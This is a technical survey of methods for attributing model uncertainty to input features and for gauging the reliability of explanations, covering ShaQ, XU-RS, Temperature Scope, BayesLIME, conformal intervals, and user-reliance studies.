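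Most of the evidence for uncertainty attribution comes from small networks and tabular data. The fully connected layers in Schiller and colleagues' networks had 50 neurons each, and Iversen and colleagues' tabular network had four hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. The largest vision network named in these studies is VGG-16, which is very different from current vision transformers.

Computing the attributions should not be the main obstacle to using the covariance method on larger models. It takes one attribution per ensemble member, and although the full matrix for a 224 × 224-pixel image would have 2.5 billion entries, one can compute the diagonal and marginal scores without it. The computation needed for the ensemble itself is more of a problem. Varying only the last layer, as Schiller and colleagues did with dropconnect, reduces it, but the members then share all earlier layers. If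 those layers discard a feature, every member ignores it, and the attribution can't identify it as a source of uncertainty.

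## Which words make a language model uncertain

Varying a large language model's input is much easier than training an ensemble. If a question is ambiguous, one can write out its possible meanings, have the same model answer each version, and see how much of the uncertainty goes away.

### Clarifying the whole question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the example "Who is the president of this country?" A language model first generates clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The model under study then answers the question once with each clarification added. If $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $C$ the clarification, the entropy of the combined answers has two parts:

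$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{removed by clarifying}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]}_{\text{left afterwards}}$$

This is the ensemble formula with clarifications in place of members, but here disagreement indicates ambiguity, so it counts as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the country is equally likely to be the US or France. The model always gives the same name for the US but splits evenly between two names for France. The combined answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an entropy of 1.04 nats. Clarifying the country removes 0.69 nats. The remaining 0.35 nats come from the model's uncertainty about who the French president is, so rewording the question won't remove them.

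Hou and colleagues caution that the remainder measures the model's lack of knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a request to name any French city is clear, but the answers would still vary.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that the answers depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the question. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. If a model knows only one of the dates and gives it for both series, the answers agree and the ambiguity goes unnoticed. The opposite error can occur when two clarifications with the same meaning get different answers only because they are worded differently.

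The method therefore leaves out the answers. It generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. On three benchmarks, its average AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. Neither score is very good, but the new method needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

Leaving out the answers also changes what the score measures. A question about the world's tallest building may not specify whether to measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same either way. Nahum and colleagues count this as hidden ambiguity, which could matter if the user asks a follow-up question. An explanation of the model's uncertainty about the present answer should exclude this ambiguity because it doesn't add to that uncertainty.

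### How ShaQ divides the uncertainty among phrases

A single score for the whole question doesn't tell the user which part to rewrite. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide it among phrases. Their method, ShaQ, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the phrases that could have more than one meaning.
2. For each phrase, it generates three clarifications, without considering those of the other phrases.
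3. The model answers the question five times under every combination of clarifications. A language model then clusters all the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.
4. For every subset of the phrases, ShaQ computes how much clarifying them lowers the entropy on average. Each phrase's score is its Shapley value, with this fall in entropy as the target.

For a subset $A$ of the phrases, with clarifications $c_A$, the fall is

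$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\big[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\big]$$

Two phrases have nine combinations of clarifications and need 45 answers, while four phrases need 405. ShaQ reuses these answers for every subset, averaging the answer distributions over the three clarifications of each phrase left unclarified. With this averaging, clarifying another phrase never raises the estimated average entropy, as it could by chance if each subset had its own samples. The scores are therefore never negative, and they add up to the total uncertainty that clarification removes.

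Lee and colleagues explain their choice of Shapley values with the sentence "The man in the suit walked into the bank", followed by a question about whether he went to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Leave-one-out would measure how much entropy a phrase accounts for after every other phrase is clarified.

Suppose the story has only two readings, which are equally likely. Either a customer enters a financial institution, or a robber hides on a riverbank. The answer is "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, so the entropy is 0.69. Clarifying either "the man in the suit" or "the bank" also settles what the other means. Leave-one-out therefore gives both phrases a score of 0, although they cause all the uncertainty. Shapley values give each phrase 0.35.

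However, ShaQ clarifies each phrase independently, so it would also place the customer on the riverbank and the robber in the financial institution. If only the customer in the financial institution makes a deposit, one combination in four gives "yes", and the total entropy is 0.56. Clarifying one phrase removes 0.22, and clarifying the other removes the remaining 0.35. Leave-one-out now gives each phrase 0.35, which adds up to more than the total. The Shapley values are 0.28 each.

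If clarifications are independent, leave-one-out never gives a phrase less than its Shapley value, because knowing what the other phrases mean can only make a clarification more informative about the answer. ShaQ's estimates therefore can't reproduce the case where clarifying one phrase settles the meaning of another, which was a main reason for using Shapley values. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that generating clarifications independently ignores links between phrases, and suggest filtering out contradictory combinations in future work.

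### How well ShaQ works

Lee and colleagues used AmbigQA and AmbiEnt to test whether ShaQ's total score is higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some with several valid answers. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares ShaQ's AUROC with that of the method of Hou and colleagues, which clarifies the whole input.

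| Dataset | Answering model | ShaQ | Whole-input clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.765 | 0.513 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.507 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.636 | 0.646 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.642 | 0.634 |

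The AmbiEnt sample had only 150 pairs, which gives each AUROC a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, but the gap of about 0.2 is much too large to be due to chance. ShaQ's advantage on AmbigQA was small, and with GPT-5.4-mini ShaQ did slightly worse. Part of the AmbiEnt result may come from the prompts, because the examples the researchers wrote for ShaQ covered the same categories as the test, namely clear pairs and pairs with ambiguity in either sentence or both.

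These results don't show whether ShaQ identifies the right phrases. Its phrase scores add up to the total, so dividing that total differently would not change the AUROC. Using only the highest phrase score, which does depend on the division, gave nearly the same AUROC on AmbiEnt (0.778). Neither dataset marks which phrases are ambiguous, so the researchers could not check the scores directly.

Leave-one-out scored 0.490 on AmbiEnt and 0.504 on AmbigQA with GPT-4, no better than chance. This is surprising because leave-one-out and Shapley values are identical by definition when an input has only one ambiguous phrase. Noisy entropy estimates may therefore explain part of the gap between the two methods, in addition to how they treat interactions.

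The individual examples are more encouraging. In one question, the model that lists ambiguous phrases included "ten commandments of computer ethics" by mistake, since it is a proper name. ShaQ attributed almost none of the uncertainty to it, because clarifying it barely changed the answers. The method can correct false alarms like this one, but it can't score an ambiguous phrase that is missing from the list.

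Lee and colleagues also simulated users by giving a language model an ambiguous AmbigQA question and the output of one uncertainty method, then telling it to clarify the question. With ShaQ's phrase scores, the model edited 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell by 0.039. With only a semantic entropy score, it edited 6.5 words, and the entropy fell by 0.033. With the score from whole-input clarification, the entropy rose by 0.063.

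The difference between 0.039 and 0.033 is tiny. Entropy started at about 0.375, so these are reductions of roughly 10% with ShaQ and 9% with semantic entropy. The average edit counts are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test used only 33 questions. The test also didn't include a user who saw the list of ambiguous phrases without their scores, so it is unclear whether the Shapley values helped. A fall in entropy doesn't show that the simulated user kept the meaning a real person had in mind.

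The researchers then applied ShaQ to staged interviews between doctors and patients, using only the conversation up to each remark. When a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", which could mean pus or blood, ShaQ flagged the phrase, and the doctor's next question was about blood. It also flagged unclear questions from doctors. These are selected examples, and the researchers gave no count of how often ShaQ flagged phrases that nobody needed to clarify, so they show only that such a warning is possible.

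### Credal width and XU-RS

Clarification can't explain uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that represent this uncertainty by assigning probability to sets of answers as well as to single answers. For a medical question with options A, B, C and D, such a classifier might assign 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to the set "B or C", without dividing that 0.8 between them.

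The probability of C is then at least 0.1, and at most 0.9 if C receives all of the shared probability. The gap of 0.8 is the credal width. If $m(S)$ is the probability assigned to the set $S$, the width of answer $c$ is

$$W_c = \sum_{S \ni c,\ |S| > 1} m(S)$$

XU-RS applies Expected Gradients to the width of the model's chosen answer, with other medical questions as baselines. A token's score is the Euclidean norm of the contributions from its embedding, so it doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the width.

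Achara and colleagues tested the scores on two classifiers, one built on SmolLM3-3B and the other on Llama-2-7B, using 100 medical exam questions for each. They set the embedding of the highest-scoring token to zero, measured the change in width and compared it with the average change for randomly chosen tokens. The highest-scoring token changed the width by 0.038 more on SmolLM3 and 0.045 more on Llama 2. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

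The test shows that the ranking contains some information, but the test is easy to pass. The random tokens included many ordinary words unlikely to matter, and zeroed embeddings are unlike any input the models were trained on. The width itself is a weak predictor of errors. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.634 on SmolLM3 and 0.598 on Llama 2, compared with 0.680 and 0.671 for the plain probability of the chosen answer.

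Rescaling makes the highlighted words harder to interpret. The classifier's raw values usually add up to more than 1, so it divides them by their total. The total exceeded 1 on at least 95.8% of the test questions for every classifier examined. Suppose the raw values are 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A. The width of C is then 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If a word in the question raises the value for A to 0.9, the width of C falls to 0.4, although the evidence about B and C hasn't changed. A highlighted word may therefore concern a different answer from the one XU-RS is explaining.

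Achara and colleagues also warn that a token ranking can be stable even when the attribution values are wrong. On four invented questions, drawing more samples for Expected Gradients left the ranking almost unchanged, with a median rank correlation of 0.995. But the sum of the contributions differed from the width difference it should have equaled by a median of 0.065, well above the researchers' limit of 0.01. With zeroed embeddings as the baseline, the rank correlation was 0.984 and the error was 0.643, on a scale where the width can't exceed 1.

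Even contributions with the correct sum can explain the wrong difference. One invented question included a test result that distinguished between two diagnoses. Adding the result lowered the width by 0.479. To use the version without the result as a baseline, the researchers had to align the two prompts by filling gaps with padding, which changed the baseline's width. Measured from the padded baseline, the change was an increase of 0.003, and the contributions added up to almost exactly that. Comparing the baseline's width before and after padding is enough to detect this problem.

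### What makes the next-token distribution sharper

Jacobian Scopes, the gradient methods of Liu and colleagues, need no special classifier. The version that explains confidence is called Temperature Scope. A language model's last layer produces a vector $y$, and a fixed matrix $W$ converts it into the logits $z$. If $\hat{y}$ is the direction of this vector and $\|y\|$ its length, then

$$z = W y = \|y\|\,W\hat{y}$$

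Making the vector longer multiplies every logit by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does. Temperature Scope therefore uses this length as its target and scores each token by the norm of its gradient. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

Liu and colleagues prove that ranking tokens by their effect on the length of $y$ gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the entropy, as long as the direction of $y$ stays fixed. But a word can also change the direction. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the logits are the two numbers in $y$. At (2, 0), the more likely token has a probability of 88%. At (1.41, 1.41), the vector is equally long, but both tokens have a probability of 50%. Temperature Scope would miss a word that affected the model's confidence only by changing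 the direction of $y$.

Fisher Scope, a related method, accounts for changes in direction. It finds the change in $y$ that would most alter the whole distribution and measures each token's influence along that direction. This identifies words that affect the prediction, whether they make it more certain, less certain or just different.

The evaluation covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. Each test zeroed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Jacobian Scope significantly outperformed the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The comparison favours the Scopes somewhat, because the best of the three was chosen after the results were known. On translation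 with the largest Gemma model, Temperature Scope did worse than all the other attribution methods.

The log-probability of the correct token doesn't measure uncertainty, because removing a word can lower it by making the model confident in a wrong answer. A direct test of Temperature Scope would measure the change in entropy instead. Liu and colleagues also note that the first tokens of a prompt can get high scores because of attention sinks, positions that attract attention regardless of their content.

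### Which results tell a user what to fix

A word that strongly affects a model's uncertainty isn't necessarily one the user should change. In "What is the capital of Australia?", replacing "Australia" with the name of an obscure island could make a model much less certain, so a gradient method may well highlight "Australia" even though nothing is wrong with the word. ShaQ would give it no share of the uncertainty if every reasonable clarification led to the same answer.

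*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* computes an entropy for each position in the prompt, which measures how hard the word there is to predict from the rest of the prompt. This is easy to mistake for uncertainty about the answer. In a question about Australia, for example, the entropy for "Australia" would be high because many other countries fit, even though the question has a definite answer.

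Methods that score the words in the prompt also have trouble with missing information. "Who won the championship in 2024?" doesn't name the sport, so these methods can't highlight a token for it. ShaQ can flag "the championship" and offer clarifications that name different sports.

*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) looks in the output instead for signs that a request is missing details. A language model turns a written request into commands for a network device, and the method computes the entropy of each word in those commands. High entropy on a value such as a port name suggests that the request didn't specify it, while high entropy on a command keyword suggests that the model is unsure of the task or the syntax. This works best when each part of the output corresponds to a detail the user should have given.

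The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Uncertainty it explains | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-input clarification | Text answers | Ambiguity that changes the answer | Decide whether to clarify the question |
| Clarification without answers | Generated clarifications | Ambiguity in the question | Choose the intended meaning from a list |
| ShaQ | Text answers, often dozens per question | Ambiguity that changes the answer, by phrase | Rewrite the highlighted phrase |
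| XU-RS | Weights and a specially trained classifier | Probability shared between answers | Check whether the width depends on irrelevant words |
| Temperature Scope | Weights and one backward pass | Spread of the next-token distribution, of either kind | Find words that affect confidence |
| Entropy of output words | Token probabilities | Spread at each output word, of either kind | Add a missing value to the request |

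ShaQ is most useful when the input is ambiguous, and it works through a commercial interface. It doesn't help when the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. If the model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, there is no entropy to divide among the phrases, so each one gets a score of zero. Temperature Scope would still rank the words, but none of them is the reason to distrust the answer.

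## How uncertain the explanation itself is

An attribution usually comes as a single list of scores without error bars. In the toy model, each random order of the two words gives "good" either 2 or −1, so a Shapley estimate from five orders could by chance be 1.4 or −0.4, although the exact value is 0.5. Someone who sees only one such estimate can't tell whether its sign is right.

### Which variation more computation removes

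Attribution scores can vary for four reasons: random sampling in the method, small changes to the input, retraining of the model, and the choice of method and baseline. More computation reduces only the sampling error. In the toy example, the standard error after $m$ random orders is $1.5/\sqrt{m}$, so 900 orders bring it down to 0.05.

Running the method longer doesn't reduce the other three sources of uncertainty. A slightly different input may get different scores because the model behaves differently on it, and retraining with another seed or another sample of data produces a different model. Changing the method or baseline changes what the scores measure, which is why "good" gets −1 from leave-one-out and 0.5 from Shapley values.

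Studies don't always separate sampling error in an explanation from real differences between models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes variation between runs of one method from disagreement between models or between methods. But its runs can include retraining the model with a new seed as well as drawing new background data for SHAP, so the measured spread may include both sampling error and model differences. Rerunning SHAP on one fixed model would isolate the sampling error.

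Some noise in explanations is deliberate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* points out that using differential privacy to protect the data of the person an explanation is about means adding randomness to the explanation, so it differs every time. Averaging many such explanations would reduce the noise but also weaken the protection.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP scores

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure the sampling error with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both methods assume that the model's output $y$ for a perturbed copy $z$ of the input is a linear function plus an error:

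$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ lists which features are present, $\phi$ holds their scores, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that LIME or Kernel SHAP gives the copy. Bayes' rule turns the observed outputs into a posterior distribution over the scores, which shows how plausible each value is. This distribution is centred on the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP scores, so the intervals require no further runs of the model.

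Such intervals help to judge how reliable a ranking is. Suppose two features have independent scores of 0.50 and 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their difference is 0.08, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2}$, or about 0.14. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the first feature is truly more important is only about 0.71. Raising this to 0.95 would take about 8.5 times as many perturbations, assuming the estimates stayed the same.

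Slack and colleagues also derive a rule for how many perturbations to add. After $S$ initial ones, the number still needed is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of the copies, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula treats it as the distance from the score to either end. With $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.05$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $W = 0.05$, the rule asks for 415 more perturbations, or 615 in total. Halving $W$ quadruples the total to about 2,460.

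For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the picture and the precision required. A fixed number would therefore waste computation on some pictures and be far too small for others.

The researchers checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the score computed from 10,000 perturbations. On two tabular datasets and two sets of images, the 95% intervals contained that score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP.

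### Narrow intervals and faithfulness

This check shows that an interval predicts the value the method's score will converge to, but not whether that score is faithful to the model. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of perturbations approaches infinity, the uncertainty of the scores falls to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear fit.

The toy model has a large bias of this kind. With equal weights on the four phrases, LIME gives "good" a score of 0.5, and its linear fit is off by 0.75 on every phrase. After 10,000 perturbations, the 95% interval for "good" runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. This interval is accurate for the word's average effect over the four phrases, but the effect of "good" when "not" is present is −1, far outside the interval.

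BayesLIME also estimates the error term, which would reveal this problem, so users should look at both numbers. Even a small error is limited evidence, because it is measured only on the perturbed copies, which may not resemble any real input. Slack and colleagues warn that attacks designed to fool LIME and SHAP would probably fool the Bayesian versions too.

Methods without random sampling have no sampling error, but their explanations can still be wrong. For example, gradient times input always gives a black horse's pixels a score of zero because their input values are zero, even if the model used those pixels to recognize the horse.

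### Changing the heatmap but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a picture that alter its heatmap but leave the predicted class the same. If $\phi(x)$ is the heatmap for picture $x$ and $D$ measures how much two heatmaps differ, the search looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

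In one example, the attack altered a picture of a correctly classified trailer truck so that the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck. People could not see the alteration, and the network's confidence barely changed. The attack worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Even random noise changed which pixels scored highest. The researchers randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 units in 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This figure overstates how much the heatmaps visibly changed, because a small shift to neighbouring pixels also counts as a change. According to the paper's appendix, random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps.

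A heatmap can change this easily because the slopes of a nonlinear model depend on the input. In the toy model, the slope for "good" is $2 - 3n$. If $n$ could take values between 0 and 1, moving it from 0.66 to 0.67 would change the slope from 0.02 to −0.01, while the score for a phrase with "good" would move only from −0.31 to about −0.35. The attribution would change sign while the label stayed negative. In a picture, an attacker can change the gradient a lot by combining tiny changes to thousands of pixels.

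Ghorbani and colleagues stress that these results don't show that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient is correct for both pictures, and the network's own sensitivity changes between them. But a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that also holds for nearly identical scans.

### Retraining the model

Several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied where the differences come from by training 100 networks for each setting. They varied one factor at a time (the initial weights, the order of the training examples or the dropout pattern) and kept the other two fixed. They compared two networks' attributions for an input only when both predicted the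 same class.

On the tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' most important features the most. The effects of the three sources differed less on images, where the researchers used ResNet-20, a small network. Having more networks with nearly the best accuracy did not necessarily mean more disagreement between their attributions, so neither quantity can be used as a measure of the other.

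The differences can be larger between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines accurate models of different types that make equivalent predictions but have different attributions. It proposes a reliability score for how consistent an input's explanation is across such models. Apicella and colleagues also cite a study in which large language models with similar performance but different settings gave substantially different explanations.

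*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem by using the same baseline and the same list of named concepts across training runs. This makes attributions from different runs easier to compare, but the models can still rely on different concepts.

Whether this variation counts as uncertainty depends on the question. Another model's attribution is irrelevant to an auditor who wants to know what one fixed model does. The variation matters if the owner plans to retrain the model, or if a scientist wants to learn about the world from its explanation.

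### Explaining the best model for the population

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses the scientist's question. It gives intervals for the explanation of the best model for the population, the one with the lowest average loss on unlimited data from the same source as the training data. Nobody has this model, so the intervals have to allow for the limited training data.

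The two questions can have different answers. The deep network trained on PASCAL ignored the horse watermark, so an audit of that network should give the watermark a score near zero. But the watermark helps predict "horse" in pictures from that source, so the best model for that population might use it. An interval for the watermark's importance in the population could then correctly exclude zero.

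Marx and colleagues propose three kinds of interval:

- The frequentist interval considers every model whose training loss is close enough to the lowest. It runs from the smallest to the largest score that any of these models gives the feature.
- The Bayesian interval draws models from the posterior distribution given the data and takes the middle 95% of their scores.
- The conformal interval starts from models drawn from a prior distribution. Each one produces new labels for the training inputs, and a fresh model learns from those labels. The distance between the two models' explanations shows how far training tends to miss. With 100 repetitions, a 95% interval extends from the trained model's score by the 96th smallest distance.

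The researchers tested the intervals on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They compared them with naive intervals based on the spread of explanations from 100 fitted models.

| Interval | Share that contained the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

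The naive interval was the narrowest and wrong about half the time. The fitted models shared a bias, probably because they used ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two features are nearly identical and only one of them matters, with a weight of 1, ridge regression tends to give each a weight of 0.5, because this lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5 and hardly changes the predictions. A hundred such models would give nearly the same wrong scores.

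The Bayesian and conformal intervals depend on the prior. When the researchers used a prior with the wrong mean, the Bayesian interval contained the true score only 75% of the time, while the conformal interval became slightly wider and contained it 99% of the time. The guarantees are less convincing for neural networks, because it is hard to choose a sensible prior for their weights. On real data, the conformal intervals clearly identified a car's weight, horsepower and engine displacement as important for its fuel consumption, but they were too wide to rank the features of a protein dataset.

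### Choosing image regions under distribution shift

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* varies a trained network without retraining it, by adding random noise to its weights. It adds more noise for pictures that are far from the training data. For each set of visible regions, it measures the gradients in every layer over several noisy copies of the network and checks how much they differ from the gradients typical of training pictures. The greedy search for important regions then favours sets with more typical gradients.

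The table compares the original searches with the new version. The classifier was trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and GroundingDINO is a model that locates objects described in words.

| Model and pictures | Insertion, original | Insertion, new | Deletion, original | Deletion, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CUB | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Classifier, other bird photographs | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
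| Classifier, pictures without animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| GroundingDINO, COCO | 0.351 | 0.373 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| GroundingDINO, distorted COCO | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Insertion scores (higher is better) improved throughout, but deletion scores (lower is better) worsened for GroundingDINO in seven of the paper's eight comparisons. The chosen regions supported the detection better on their own, but removing them left more evidence elsewhere in the image.

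A model is often less confident on unfamiliar pictures, which lowers the insertion score even for a perfect explanation. Low scores on these pictures are therefore not enough to support the paper's interpretation that the earlier explanations failed. Comparing two methods on the same pictures is more informative. The paper's method doesn't provide an interval, so a user can't tell how uncertain the chosen regions are.

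### Letting uncertainty decide what to show

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty to choose the kind of explanation. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the user sees only a message that the model lacks training for this input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the user sees a counterfactual, here the most similar training example with a different label. If both are low, the user sees SHAP scores.

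The reasoning is that classes overlap where aleatoric uncertainty is high, so counterfactuals should be close and SHAP scores should be unstable. On ten tabular datasets with three ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals in 28 of 30 cases and with less stable SHAP scores in 27. Correlations between uncertainty and SHAP instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68.

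The strongest results for counterfactuals are less surprising than they look because they come from an uncertainty estimate based on the nearest training examples. This estimate is high when examples with different labels lie close together, and in that case the nearest counterfactual must also be close.

Withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high makes sense if people would take them as facts about the world, but it is less helpful for an audit. If a model trained only on horses and cows labels a camel "horse", an engineer may want to see which part of the picture led to the mistake.

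### Which methods are affordable for large models

Sampling error is the easiest part to measure, because BayesLIME computes its intervals from runs that LIME needs anyway. But the runs can take a long time. If one pass through a language model takes 0.07 seconds, explaining one target in one answer takes 14 seconds with 200 perturbations and about 23 minutes with 20,000.

Testing how much an explanation varies under small changes to the input requires one attribution per altered copy, so 20 copies with AttnLRP take 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Comparing several baselines for Integrated Gradients also takes a manageable amount of computation. For text, the altered copies would have to be paraphrases, and a paraphrase can change the meaning.

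Adding noise to the weights avoids retraining but can still require a lot of computation inside a search. Greedy search over 49 regions evaluates 1,225 sets, so ten noisy copies would require 12,250 forward passes, each with a backward pass for the gradients. The noisy copies also stay close to one trained model, so they may miss differences that retraining would produce.

The conformal intervals of Marx and colleagues require training about 100 new models, which is feasible for the small networks they tested but not for a large language model. Retraining only a small set of added weights would take far less computation, but the interval would leave out all variation from the original training.

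## Whether explanations and uncertainty help people decide

Most people who see an explanation or a confidence score are deciding whether to use a single answer, not auditing the model.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by having people answer each question alone, then showing them the model's answer and letting them change their own. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep the right answer when they were first right and the model was wrong.

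Suppose a person switches to the model's answer on 12 of 20 questions of the first kind and keeps their own answer on 7 of 10 questions of the second kind. RAIR is then 0.6 and RSR is 0.7. Someone who always follows the model has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so neither ratio is enough alone. An explanation can also raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but to a lower RSR than no explanation.

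Both ratios leave out questions on which the person and the model agree from the start, because such cases don't clearly show reliance (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). They also leave out cases where both are wrong at first but the person ends up right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, includes a classification that counts these latter cases as appropriate reliance. The review finds little research on whether the competing measures are valid across fields.

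Other studies collect only the final answer. If a model is right with probability $a$, and people follow its right answers at a rate $x$ and reject its wrong ones at a rate $y$, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,x + (1-a)\,y$$

Someone who always follows the model is as accurate as the model. To do better than a model that is right 75% of the time, people must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. They often fail to do so. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

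### Early experiments with confidence scores and heatmaps

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted from census data whether someone had a high income. When they saw the model's confidence, they followed it more on the cases where it was confident. A list of how much each feature contributed did not have this effect. Neither made the final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that to improve accuracy, people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its errors.

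In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people do tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Working with the model improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

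Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians recognise a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

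Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The biased model's heatmaps contained a clue to its bias, much like the horse watermark, but most of the drop in accuracy remained. However, the clinicians judged single cases in an online survey, without the many heatmaps from one model that helped researchers find shortcuts with SpRAy.

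### What language models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) examines how well people can judge a language model's answers from its text alone. In the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

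With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities, which participants did not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions from all levels of model confidence and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

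A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and the phrase.

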